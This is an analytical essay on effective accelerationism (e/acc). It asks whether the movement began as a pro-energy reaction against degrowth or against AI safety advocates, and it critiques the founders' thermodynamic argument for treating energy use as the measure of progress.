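# Is effective accelerationism a pro-energy reaction against degrowth?

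## The movement, its texts and the claim

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter and the newsletter platform Substack in 2022. Its supporters want technology, markets and artificial intelligence to advance faster, and they distrust regulation, especially of AI. The name comes partly from accelerationism, an older line of thought that goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism as a force that remakes society as it intensifies. "Effective" is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Part of EA works on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and e/acc supporters tend to think this work does more harm than good. In 2023 the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their social media profiles, and newspapers began to write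 about the movement.

People often describe e/acc as also opposing environmentalists who want the world to produce and consume less. On this view, e/acc is a pro-energy reaction by engineers against people who think growth is the problem. The technology investor Joe Lonsdale (2024) interviewed Guillaume Verdon, the movement's co-founder, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, a podcast episode released on 31 January 2024. The episode's description says that Verdon started e/acc as "a cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements". Degrowth is a movement for a planned reduction of production and consumption, and "doomers" are people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster.

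Verdon has talked this way too, so outsiders did not invent the description. Nadia Asparouhova's New Atlantis essay *Tech Strikes Back* (2024) quotes him as saying that the old culture war ran between left and right, and that now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death." Still, Lonsdale's sentence is a sympathetic host's summary, published twenty months after the movement's first post. It is good evidence of how sympathizers saw e/acc in early 2024, but much weaker evidence of what its founders intended in the spring of 2022.

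### The founders

Verdon is a French Canadian physicist from Montreal. He studied black holes and the early universe, then worked on machine learning for quantum computers at Google and at X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company. He quit, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors. He later founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware that exploits thermodynamics, the physics of heat, energy and disorder.

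In the same period, Verdon ran an anonymous Twitter account as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), that he opened it to try out ideas he would have held back under his own name. Many of those ideas applied thermodynamics to societies and economies, which is how energy became so prominent in the movement's thinking.

Verdon's co-founder uses the pseudonym bayeslord, a reference to Bayesian statistics. In the Fridman interview, Verdon said bayeslord was a different person and still anonymous, "luckily and hopefully forever".

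Crediting the movement to two founders slightly simplifies its origins. Know Your Meme, an encyclopaedia of internet culture, preserves a tweet from around the time of the launch in which a user called jayden announces having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tags Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Swarthy. Asparouhova says that Verdon and a handful of others had already been holding late-night voice discussions on Twitter since the early months of the Covid pandemic, and that many of them were frustrated with the large technology companies where they worked.

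Effective accelerationism has no organisation behind it. Verdon told Fridman that he only puts out tweets and blog posts, that he should not control the movement, and that anyone who dislikes part of it is free to start a variant, or "fork". General claims about what e/acc believes are therefore risky, since a supporter with the label in a profile may have joined for the nuclear power, the AI or the jokes. The best evidence of why the movement arose is what the people who started it wrote at the time, which counts for more than later accounts, including Verdon's.

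### The texts in order

The first post came from Swarthy on 31 May 2022. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* describes it as a long definition of the new term that also defended e/acc against being confused with effective altruism or with right-accelerationism, one of several political offshoots of Land's ideas. Verdon announced the movement the same month, as Beff Jezos, in a tweet that opened "Introducing effective accelerationism". He later admitted to Asparouhova that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. Early e/acc writing often has this tone, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one slogan.

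The fullest early statement followed on 10 July 2022, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (hereafter the Notes) on Substack. The Notes are a list of points, "quickly put together", that build on one another. Jezos and bayeslord argue that life arose because matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into forms that are good at capturing that energy. They describe intelligence as a faster version of the same process, companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as the intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones. They conclude that markets should run freely and that people should help the process along, and they close with replies to people who fear advanced AI. Near the end, they refer readers to "the original post by Swarthy", which confirms that Swarthy's post came first.

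Another Substack post, "What the F* is e/acc?", sets out four goals. Humanity should harness more energy, which in the short term "almost certainly means nuclear fission". It should adopt policies that favour population and economic growth. It should also build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and develop transport to other planets and stars. The post was in circulation by 29 December 2023, when Fridman read the goals aloud in the interview and treated them as Verdon's own writing. Verdon answered without correcting him. The post is therefore a fair guide to what the movement wanted by the end of 2023, though a poorer guide to why the movement began.

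On 1 December 2023 Forbes named Verdon as the man behind Beff Jezos. Its reporters had compared recordings of his talks with the voice of Beff Jezos in Twitter's audio rooms and gone through company filings. Verdon confirmed the story but objected to it, telling Fridman that the magazine had justified the story as being in the public interest when his account had only just reached 50,000 followers.

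Before December 2023 the record consists mostly of pseudonymous posts, tweets and audio chats. Verdon then gave long interviews under his own name, with Fridman that same month, with Lonsdale in January 2024, and on the podcast *Just Asking Questions* later in 2024. The Poddtoppen listing for that episode, *Must we accelerate AI innovation?*, introduces him through the Forbes story. In July 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu published another interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, recorded for a documentary film. Its chapters cover AI doom, the physics behind e/acc, Verdon's account of how the movement started, and the debate over pausing AI. The interviews are clearer and much less ironic than the early posts, but they are recollections by a man who had become the public face of a movement and the head of an AI hardware company.

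### The terms

Degrowth began among activists in France in the early 2000s and has since become an international movement and a field of academic research. Vincent Liegey, a French degrowth activist, traces this history in an interview with Kristóf Szombati (2025), *Survival, Resistance and Readiness in Dark Times*. Supporters call for a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption, chiefly in rich countries, to relieve pressure on the environment and share wealth more evenly. They are not calling for a recession, which also shrinks an economy but is unplanned.

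"Malthusian" refers to Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834). A post on a history blog, ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), traces the idea of the "Malthusian trap" to his *Essay on the Principle of Population* of 1798. Roughly, Malthus held that population can grow faster than the food supply. When harvests improve, more children survive, and the larger population consumes the gain until most people are back near subsistence. Writers now use the word more broadly for anyone who thinks that population or consumption will outrun resources unless something holds it down. It is usually a criticism, and few people apply it to themselves.

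"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a term e/acc coined for its opponents. Asparouhova defines decels as "proponents of a passive, overly cautious approach to the future". The label can cover a researcher who wants a pause in AI development, a regulator, a manager at a large technology company and a degrowth economist, though these people may agree on almost nothing. Readers who take "decel" to mean "degrowther" will therefore find degrowth throughout e/acc's writing, while those who take it to mean "AI safety advocate" will find hardly any. "Degrowth" can be just as loose. When Verdon says that degrowth is death, he may mean the French movement and its economists, or slowing down in general.

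In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as turning a wheel or building a cell. At a steady temperature, it is F = U − TS, where U is the system's total internal energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy, a measure of how widely the energy has spread among the system's parts. The sea holds far more energy than a tank of fuel, but a ship cannot run on the sea's heat because the water around the hull is all at much the same temperature, so the heat has nowhere to flow. Nearly all the energy in the fuel is available to do work. In the Notes, Jezos and bayeslord say that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They see living things and civilisations as devices for doing this.

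The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations by the power they use. As Verdon explained it to Fridman, a Type I civilisation produces as much power as all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Type II harnesses the Sun's whole output, and Type III harnesses a whole galaxy's. Kardashev was thinking about how astronomers might detect distant civilisations by their radio signals. In e/acc, moving up the scale has become a goal, expressed as "climb the Kardashev gradient".

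### Three statements in one

With the terms in place, the description of e/acc as a pro-energy reaction against degrowth comes apart into three statements:

1. The movement arose against degrowth.
2. Growing energy use is the measure of progress.
3. Degrowth and environmentalism are Malthusian and hold civilisation back.

Whether e/acc arose against degrowth is a historical question that dated texts can mostly settle. Whether energy use measures progress is partly a question for physicists and researchers who study energy and living standards, and partly a question of value, since someone has to decide what counts as progress. The charge against degrowth and environmentalism is about what their supporters believe and what their proposals would do, so it can be checked against their own work.

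Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. Energy use could be an excellent measure of progress even if Verdon and bayeslord had never thought about degrowth in 2022, because a measure's merit does not depend on why someone chose it. And even if they founded e/acc out of anger at degrowth economists, they could still have chosen a bad measure, one that ranks a wasteful and miserable society above a thrifty and healthy one.

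Rejecting energy use as the measure of progress does not refute the charge that degrowth is Malthusian and would harm civilisation. An economist who cares about incomes and life expectancy rather than energy use may well think that a planned contraction would do great harm. Someone else may accept that progress means more energy and still think "Malthusian" is the wrong word for degrowth, since Malthus worried about population and degrowth is mostly concerned with consumption in rich countries. A warning about limits can also be Malthusian without being harmful, because it may be correct, and a civilisation that heeded it would then be better off.

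Verdon's own criticism of degrowth varies in severity. Talking to Fridman, he contrasted a "de-growth, ESG approach" (ESG refers to the environmental, social and governance standards that investors apply to companies) with that of the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In his paraphrase, the degrowth side wants to "manage our way out of a climate crisis", while Musk wants to innovate a way out. Here the two sides disagree about how to solve the same problem. This criticism is much milder than "degrowth is death", and critics who refute that slogan still have to answer it.

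The logic of e/acc opposes degrowth, but that doesn't establish that the movement began as a reply to it. Verdon told Fridman that the core of e/acc is the belief that a thermodynamic process of adaptation "got us here", that this process is good, and that people should keep it going. To anyone who accepts that, a proposal to use less energy looks like a proposal to work against life itself. This makes it easy to assume that degrowth was the enemy from the start, but finding out what the founders were replying to in 2022 requires reading what they wrote.

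## Whom the founders said they were opposing

### The opponents of 2022

The words "degrowth", "Malthus", "climate" and "environmentalism" never occur in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's founding document, and Jezos and bayeslord do not discuss the same ideas under other names. (This applies only to the written text, as an image or embedded post seems to have followed a line near the end that introduces e/acc "in a nutshell".) The omission would be odd if e/acc were a movement against degrowth, especially as the two writers name several other opponents. They criticise top-down control of society, over-regulation of new technology, "anti-AGI factions of EA" and "AGI alarmists" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

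Apart from the physics, the Notes give the most space to the case against control, which relies on a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. As Jezos and bayeslord state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If all the members are equally fit, selection cannot improve the population. Fisher's theorem covered only part of the genetic variation in a population, but Jezos and bayeslord extend the idea to companies, technologies and governments. They infer that a society must keep many different things in competition to adapt, and that regulators slow progress by making things more alike.

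Jezos and bayeslord think no planner, however clever, could do better than competition. They argue that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that small errors soon become large ones in a chaotic system. In their view, even a state that watched everyone all the time would have to reason with models simple enough for people to understand. They add that a corrupt leader harms the whole hierarchy.

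Jezos and bayeslord never use this argument against degrowth, although it would apply, since degrowth relies on planning. The argument is about who should decide, not how much energy people should use. By the same reasoning, a government would be wrong to order a thousand nuclear reactors, but there would be nothing wrong with a free market in which people ended up using less energy. The Notes are pro-energy, since the physics in them favours civilisations that capture more of it, but they don't present this as a reply to anyone who wants to use less.

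The line that comes closest to degrowth is a warning near the end against keeping humanity and civilisation "in a static equilibrium". In context, Jezos and bayeslord seem to be objecting mostly to freezing humanity itself, and it is hard to read the line as an attack on economists who want an economy that neither grows nor shrinks. It belongs to a list of replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists", and the other replies are about whether advanced AI might lack consciousness and whether intelligence should stay in human form. Just before it, they write that we would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared its own evolutionary offshoots. In July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, they were already using "deceleration" to mean resistance to AI.

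### A joke at effective altruism's expense

In early March 2023, nine months before Forbes identified Verdon, the founders described how the movement began. They were talking in a Twitter audio room with Marc Andreessen; Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit; and a speaker called Anton. Someone typed the transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, by hand, so the exact wording may be off.

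Verdon said that he and his friends had started "ripping on EAs and AI safety", and on what he called the "hall monitor complex", meaning people who want to control how others live. They bonded over this and, because effective altruism was popular, decided to "troll them a bit". He thought a user called Zesty had come up with the name. Later in the conversation he described e/acc as "a revolt against top-down authoritarian control" and traced it to talented engineers crushed by the bureaucracy of large technology companies. He wanted them to realise they could quit and start something.

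Bayeslord had a more specific worry about global surveillance. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper on the possibility that some future technology will make it easy for small groups to destroy civilisation. Bayeslord, who admitted he was paraphrasing loosely, described Bostrom's remedy as a world government with predictive policing and surveillance of everyone. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," bayeslord said. The idea seemed more realistic to him after Covid, and more so as Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major EA donor, gained political influence. He recalled discussing it with Verdon "last January", which probably means January 2022, a few months before the launch.

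Someone in the room then asked what policies the decels were proposing. Bayeslord talked about Bankman-Fried's downfall, the difficulty of interesting regulators in AI, and export controls. Masad asked about attempts to regulate graphics processors, and bayeslord added licences for training AI models. Nobody mentioned carbon taxes, limits on consumption or the closure of power stations. The timing may have influenced the answers, because the trained parameters of Meta's LLaMA model had appeared on BitTorrent that day and the speakers were excited about it. Even so, the speakers could easily have mentioned degrowth here if it had been their main enemy.

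Some evidence points the other way, and the best of it is an exchange with Andreessen. He told the founders that society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, that people needed more technology and economic growth, and that politics turns into a fight over fixed resources when growth is slow. He then asked, "Is that e/acc?" Verdon replied, "Nailed it." Within ten months of the launch, Verdon had therefore accepted a definition of the movement centered on growth, without any mention of AI. He also thought that theoretical physics had stagnated since the 1970s.

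But opposing stagnation differs from opposing degrowth, because an economy can stagnate without anyone wanting it to, whereas degrowth is a programme that people argue for. Andreessen blamed a change in culture that he associated with the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that new things count as harmful until someone shows that they are safe. That rule might appeal to drug regulators as well as to degrowth supporters. Two other speakers, Anton and Masad, came closer to the environmental dispute, though neither was a founder. Anton said that his family had lived under "Malthusian ideologies" and that such ideologies cause enormous suffering once in power. Masad accused the World Bank and the United Nations of keeping poor countries from using basic technology, and said that decels are typically rich people. The speakers hardly mentioned energy, though Verdon said that cloud computing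 would need nuclear power at some point.

### Degrowth arrives in late 2023

In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on his investment firm's website. The ideas it lists as enemies include "de-growth" and "the limits of growth", but also "sustainability", "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle. Andreessen also wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of rich countries and then multiply it a thousandfold. He recommends the work of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, among others.

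Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" resembles the popular description of e/acc. It presents abundant energy as a goal and degrowth as an enemy, and it endorses the movement's founders. But it appeared seventeen months after the launch, and Andreessen, an investor, had told the founders in March that he wasn't sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist. The manifesto is better evidence of what e/acc's most powerful ally believed than of why Verdon and bayeslord started the movement.

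The four goals in "What the F* is e/acc?", which Fridman read aloud that December, also bring the movement closer to the popular description. Energy comes first, growth in population and the economy second, and AGI only third. People who share Malthus's fears would object to the second goal, as would supporters of degrowth, at least in the case of rich countries. But the passage Fridman read mentions no opponents, and people can want more energy and more children without having degrowth in mind.

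Verdon brought up degrowth twice in the interview. The first time, after he and Fridman had discussed swarms of bots, he suggested that foreign adversaries had used such techniques to amplify certain ideologies in the West. He admitted that this idea was "more conspiratorial". He said that ideologies that favor deceleration, including the degrowth movement, serve "our adversaries" more than "us", and that this had been "another sort of concern" for him. His example was Germany, where he said green movements had helped to close nuclear power plants and so made the country dependent on Russian oil. In his next two sentences, he turned to slowing down AI and to OpenAI's near-collapse a few weeks earlier.

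This is the closest Verdon comes in the interview to citing degrowth as a motive. It deserves some weight because he raised the subject unprompted and seems to have been describing a concern from the movement's early days. But he called it "another" concern and gave it only a few sentences in a nearly three-hour interview. The German example also concerns opposition to nuclear power, which is a different cause from reducing production and consumption, since a person can want to close every reactor and replace them with an even larger supply of wind and solar power.

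In the second mention, Verdon contrasts degrowth with Musk. Fridman had asked about the motto "Keep building", and Verdon was explaining why he would rather people start companies than lobby politicians or set up nonprofits. He said a nonprofit stops working when its money runs out, while a profitable company sustains itself. He used climate as his example, and said e/acc was trying to get people to do as Musk does "at all scales". Degrowth appears here as an example of a bad way to change the world, in an answer mainly about entrepreneurship.

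In early 2024, which opponents were emphasized depended largely on who was describing the movement. The description of Lonsdale's episode listed degrowth alongside the doomers. Nine days later, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released its own interview with Verdon, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024). That episode's description names "AI doomers" as his opponents and doesn't mention degrowth.

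### Back to the doomers

By 2026 Verdon was again talking almost entirely about AI. The podcast Manifold's transcript of his interview with Hsu never mentions degrowth or climate. In it, his opponents are "doomers", effective altruists, the AI company Anthropic, and anyone who would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. When he asks "Why be Luddites?" near the start, he is asking why anyone would stop AI.

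Hsu asked Verdon to describe the nightmare in which the doomers win. Verdon imagined a world government that takes over the leading laboratories, persuades the public that AI is too dangerous for ordinary people, and then uses a single powerful AI to manufacture consent for whatever it wants. He said he would rather die than live in that world, or else move to Mars with Musk. Progress would slow in this scenario, and he thought such a civilisation might lack the technology to stop an asteroid. The slowdown he described comes from political control of AI, not from people consuming less to save the planet.

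Verdon said that some people want to "keep the pie small" so that they can be the ones to divide it. He was referring to people who wanted to shut down AI and consolidate power, though the remark sounds like an attack on degrowth and repeats the complaint about fixed resources that he and Andreessen made in 2023.

Verdon talked about energy throughout, including nuclear fusion, climbing the Kardashev scale, and a Dyson swarm, which is a vast number of satellites that would collect the Sun's power. He even gave an environmental reason for the swarm, saying that moving computers into space would put less stress on the Earth's resources. He was therefore as pro-energy in 2026 as ever, and he made his case without contrasting it with degrowth.

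He also told the film-makers that, because social media rewards extremes, he had looked at the spectrum from safety to "unfettered acceleration" and deliberately taken the public position opposite the prevailing view. He wanted to prevent the over-regulation of AI, and he thought his side had won, "at least for now". He gave this account four years later, in circumstances that favoured it, since he was speaking for a film about AI at a Berkeley venue where many of the people he was criticising work. It is credible because it agrees with what he and bayeslord wrote in July 2022 and said in March 2023.

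### One word for two opponents

The early opponents were mostly people worried about AI, but many accounts put degrowth beside them, or even in their place. This is largely because some popular accounts treat the word "decel" as e/acc's name for the degrowth movement, which turns years of jokes about AI safety into an argument about economics.

Verdon encouraged the confusion because he saw a common pattern in many different pessimistic ideologies, which he described to Fridman as a "decel mind virus complex". If that pattern is real, it makes sense to have one word for it. But an AI safety researcher can want cheap nuclear power, more housing and faster drug trials, and still want to pause work on the largest AI models. A degrowth economist may have no opinion about AGI.

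Musk shows how badly the label works, because he is an accelerationist on energy and industry but something close to a decel on AI. Verdon presented him as the model accelerationist when discussing climate. Fridman then pointed out that Musk had long warned about the existential risks of AI. Verdon conceded that this was "somewhat" of a contradiction, because Musk opposes regulation in many areas but supports it for AI. He suggested that Musk was really worried about OpenAI cornering the market, and advised looking at Musk's actions and not just his words.

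### What the critics make of it

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who criticises both e/acc and EA, thinks the two movements are much closer than they pretend. In *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig, December 2023), Torres pictures the camps as points on a map, with e/acc and EA appearing in the same place when viewed from a few steps back. The field of AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, is some distance from both. Torres thinks the most significant difference between e/acc and EA is that accelerationists consider the existential risk from AGI very low or nonexistent.

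Torres also includes the environment on this map, but places the environmental impacts of AI among the concerns of AI ethics. If that is right, e/acc began as a dispute between closely related groups over the risks of a technology that both considered enormously important, and environmentalists were never really part of it. This reading fits the founders' own story about trolling EA well. It fits bayeslord's fear of surveillance less well, because that dispute was as much about political power as about the odds of catastrophe.

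Molly White argues in *Effective obfuscation*, published in her newsletter Citation Needed, that EA and e/acc both put "a thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses. In her view, the label lets people in the industry present themselves as deep thinkers who are improving the fate of humanity. It hardly matters to her argument whether e/acc officially opposes degrowth or AI safety, because she thinks the philosophy serves to make business as usual look noble.

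The timing gives White's argument some support. Verdon told the Manifold film-makers that he wrote the Notes during his last two weeks of vacation before starting Extropic, and the founder of an AI hardware company has an obvious interest in light regulation of AI. But he published them under a pseudonym that he kept separate from the company, which would have made them poor advertising for it. White's argument is more convincing about the investors who added "e/acc" to their profiles in 2023 than about a few people talking on Twitter at three in the morning. A financial interest in a belief also doesn't show that the belief is insincere or false.

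Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and philosophy of progress, considers e/acc more a mood than a philosophy. This seems to me the most useful of the three criticisms for understanding where degrowth fits, because a mood can exist without a precise opponent. Someone tired of hearing that the future will be terrible may be equally annoyed by a forecast of AI catastrophe, a lecture about consumption and a manager who says no.

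The founders could reasonably argue that e/acc opposed degrowth from the beginning, even if nobody wrote the word down, because it was a revolt against pessimism and slowing down wherever they appeared. Verdon told Fridman that in late 2021 and early 2022 he saw pessimism about technology and the future spreading online. He thought it was self-fulfilling, because people who expect a worse future do less to build a better one. He also complained of pressure towards uniformity "in every aspect of life", from speech to the running of companies to AI research. In the 2023 audio room, he said that gifted friends had become depressed about the future and that he had heard of suicides. Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, likewise treats accelerationism as an overdue correction to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

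I think this defence is plausible, and the exchange with Andreessen supports it, but it is a weaker claim than the popular one. A revolt against pessimism in general could have happened even if nobody had proposed degrowth. It is harder to imagine e/acc, with its name and its jokes, without effective altruism.

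## Energy use as the measure of progress

Most people who want cheap, plentiful energy want it for what they can do with it. Verdon makes a stronger claim. He told Fridman that e/acc measures the progress of civilisation by energy itself, and he believes that physics supports him. The argument, most of which comes from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, has five steps:

1. Matter driven by an outside source of energy tends towards forms that capture more free energy and dissipate it, which means releasing it as heat.
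2. Living things, companies, markets and civilisations are forms of this kind.
3. Futures in which civilisation captures more energy are therefore likelier than the alternatives.
4. People should help to bring those futures about.
5. Energy use therefore measures progress.

Jezos and bayeslord describe the move from prediction to advice as following the "will of the universe", by which they mean "leaning into the thermodynamic bias" towards greater and smarter civilisations. They present a goal as if it were a finding of physics, so we should examine the physics first.

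### What England's work shows

The claim about driven matter comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and calls it dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord name him as their source. They also write that the idea derives from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three separate results. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski showed how to calculate the difference in free energy between two equilibrium states from the work done in pushing a system from one towards the other, however abruptly. In 1999 Gavin Crooks found an exact rule for how much more likely a process is than its reverse. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which is decades older, applies near equilibrium and relates a system's response to a small push to its random fluctuations when left alone.

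These results are related, so the muddled name may only reflect haste. England's argument relies on Crooks's rule:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the rule with billiards. Friction stops the balls and warms the cloth. For the shot to run backwards, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat to the balls as precisely aimed pushes, which is possible in principle but will never happen in practice.

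Crooks's rule compares how likely a process is with how likely its reverse is, but Jezos and bayeslord need to compare different futures. A process can be far likelier than its reverse and still be unlikely. Marsh (2022) makes this point in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, crediting an anonymous referee. He also calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" because its link to actual physical systems is unclear.

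England and two colleagues did try to compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a collection of particles that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature while an outside force, the "drive", does work on it. For two possible outcomes, A and B, from the same starting point, they arrive at roughly this:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(A) / R(B)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

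Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as the outcome, and R is the chance of returning to the start in the same time. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, in units of kT, and Φ reflects how much that heat varies from one run to the next. Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Other things being equal, an outcome is more likely if many arrangements count as it, if no high barriers block the path to it, and if reaching it reliably releases a lot of heat.

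In their simplest example, a particle sits in the middle of three positions, with equal barriers on either side, so it is equally likely to hop left or right. They then make the energy of the left-hand position and its barrier rise and fall together. The particle tends to hop left when the barrier is low, and it gives off heat as it lands because the left-hand position is low too. The drive doesn't help it hop back, because the barrier is always at its full height relative to the left-hand position.

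This is a real physical mechanism, and Perunov and colleagues cite a suggestive experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and came to resonate at the light's frequency. But they write that maximising average dissipation alone is "not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome", because a path that releases a lot of heat on average may do so erratically, and much of the heat in a driven system comes from cycles that return it to an earlier state.

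A later simulation is even more awkward for e/acc. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) modelled 20 particles that randomly formed and broke springy bonds while an outside force shook one of them at a steady frequency. The particles could link up in about 10^39 ways. In the first version, stretched bonds were less likely to break. The network drifted towards arrangements that vibrated in time with the shaking and absorbed much more energy than a random network would, as Jezos and bayeslord would expect.

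Kachman and colleagues then changed one rule, so that stretched bonds broke more easily. Arrangements that resonated with the shaking now broke apart, and the network settled into "shattered" forms that absorbed less energy than a random network. Both results count as dissipative adaptation, because the particles absorbed energy on the way to their final form. The theory doesn't require a system that absorbed a lot of energy in the past to keep doing so. England acknowledged this in a passage that a reader quotes beneath the LessWrong essay: sometimes the likeliest outcome is "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

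### From particles to civilisations

The theory also requires surroundings that absorb heat and a drive that supplies energy from outside. A planet near a star meets both conditions, but the universe as a whole does not, as far as anyone knows, because nothing outside it is doing work on it. Jezos and bayeslord therefore misapply a result about driven systems when they write that "the universe exponentially favors" certain futures.

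Even for the Earth, the theory predicts little. The planet absorbs sunlight and eventually sends the energy back into space as heat. Plants and animals add steps in between, but bare ground would also turn the sunlight into heat. The LessWrong essayist notes that Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, receives roughly the same total amount of sunlight and has no life. The difference comes from chemistry, temperature and the routes by which one structure can turn into another. The equation includes these details, mostly in the chance of the process running back to the start, but nobody can calculate that chance for a whole planet.

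Some readers of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* thought this too harsh. One argued that a tree may well dissipate more energy than the soil beneath it. Another said that the essayist had picked unhelpful systems, and that the question should be whether any system exists that favours complex structures. This is a fair defence of England, whose mechanism might help explain how life began in a particular pool or vent, but it gives much less support to a theory of where civilisation is heading.

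Civilisation would be a poor way to produce entropy, even if that were the universe's aim. Black holes contain far more entropy than all the stars and planets. The essayist calculates that dropping a bacterial colony's food into an ordinary stellar black hole would produce more entropy than feeding it to the bacteria, however many generations they multiplied for. A civilisation that used a whole galaxy's power but stopped two such black holes from merging would prevent more entropy than it could produce in many times the present age of the universe.

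Calling companies and markets energy-capturing forms is also a problem. Living things are linked to the theory by Perunov and colleagues' argument that anything that copies itself must release some minimum amount of heat. A company, however, survives by earning more than it spends, and energy is one of its expenses. If two bakeries sell the same bread at the same price, the one with the more efficient oven has the advantage. Competition can still increase total energy use because successful companies expand, but this is an economic effect that depends on what people want to buy.

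### Entropy or utility?

The Notes also describe what happens to captured energy in two incompatible ways. Early on, it becomes entropy. Later, in discussing the "will of the universe", Jezos and bayeslord describe civilisations as extracting free energy and "converting it to utility at grander and grander scales", without explaining the change.

Suppose a hospital uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity to run a ventilator, and someone else uses one to run a heater in an empty field. Nearly all the energy ends up as heat in both cases, so at the same outdoor temperature the two produce about the same entropy. If the goal is entropy, they are equally good, even though only the ventilator helps anyone. England's equations contain no term for usefulness, so they can't be used to show that the ventilator is far better when the goal is utility.

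Jezos and bayeslord could answer that by utility they mean whatever helps a civilisation survive and grow. This would make the passage more consistent, but they would then need to define growth. If it means growth in energy use, the argument is circular. If it means more people, longer lives or more knowledge, then those are what matter and energy is a means to them.

### The will of the universe

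Even if physics did favour civilisations that use more energy, it wouldn't follow that people should want them. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that statements about what is the case do not, by themselves, tell anyone what ought to be the case. A reader illustrated this in a comment under the Notes by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The LessWrong essayist adds that infant death was also common in nature, and that nobody thinks people should have left that alone.

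When Fridman suggested being sceptical of any equation that claims to sum up human life, Verdon replied that people can't opt out of gravity by not believing in it, and that thermodynamics is likewise there "whether we like it or not". He saw himself as pointing out a fundamental truth and working out how to proceed in light of it.

This comparison is flawed because gravity acts on people whether or not they support it. If greater energy use were inevitable in the same way, decels could not prevent it and there would be no need for e/acc. Verdon himself had just said that civilisation is "not on stiff rails" and that the physics is only a statistical statement about the future. But if people can choose otherwise, they need a reason to choose more energy beyond the fact that many others will probably choose it.

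He could say that advocates help bring about the likely future, since he thinks expectations tend to fulfil themselves. This explains how a movement can affect a trend that was already likely, but not whether the movement should support the trend or oppose it.

Verdon also makes a more practical argument, that "the options are to grow or die". He argues that whatever grows fastest will dominate and the rest will be left behind. This gives people who want to survive a reason to be strong enough to withstand competitors, but that may take much less than maximum growth, and growth doesn't guarantee that people will be among the winners. Fridman raised this last point with him, citing the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection may favour AI systems over humans. Verdon replied that people run the AI systems that are useful to them, and so are shaping AI much as their ancestors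 turned wolves into dogs. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on usefulness to people, which energy use doesn't measure, since a planet of machines with no people would rank above a populated one that used less power.

Elsewhere in the interview, Verdon gives a better reason for growth. He speaks of the "preciousness of consciousness" and of a responsibility to preserve and spread it, including for people not yet born. Many people who have never heard of dissipative adaptation would agree. But this is a moral belief, under which energy is valuable because it supports conscious life.

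### Can anyone game energy?

Energy might still be a good measure of progress even if physics doesn't establish it as the goal. Verdon argues for it by criticizing the alternatives. He told Fridman that effective altruists count "hedons", or units of pleasure, and that this leads to bad answers, such as devoting great effort to reducing the pain of farmed shrimp or letting people scroll through TikTok forever because it feels good. He objects to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, because it depends on a currency whose own value changes. Energy, he argues, is physical and objective and "cannot be gamed". In his 2026 interview with Hsu, he again called the capture of free energy a better metric than the reduction of suffering.

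He has a point about objectivity. A joule is the same in every country and every century, whereas economists have to make contestable adjustments to compare incomes across them. A power station's output would also be hard to fake for long.

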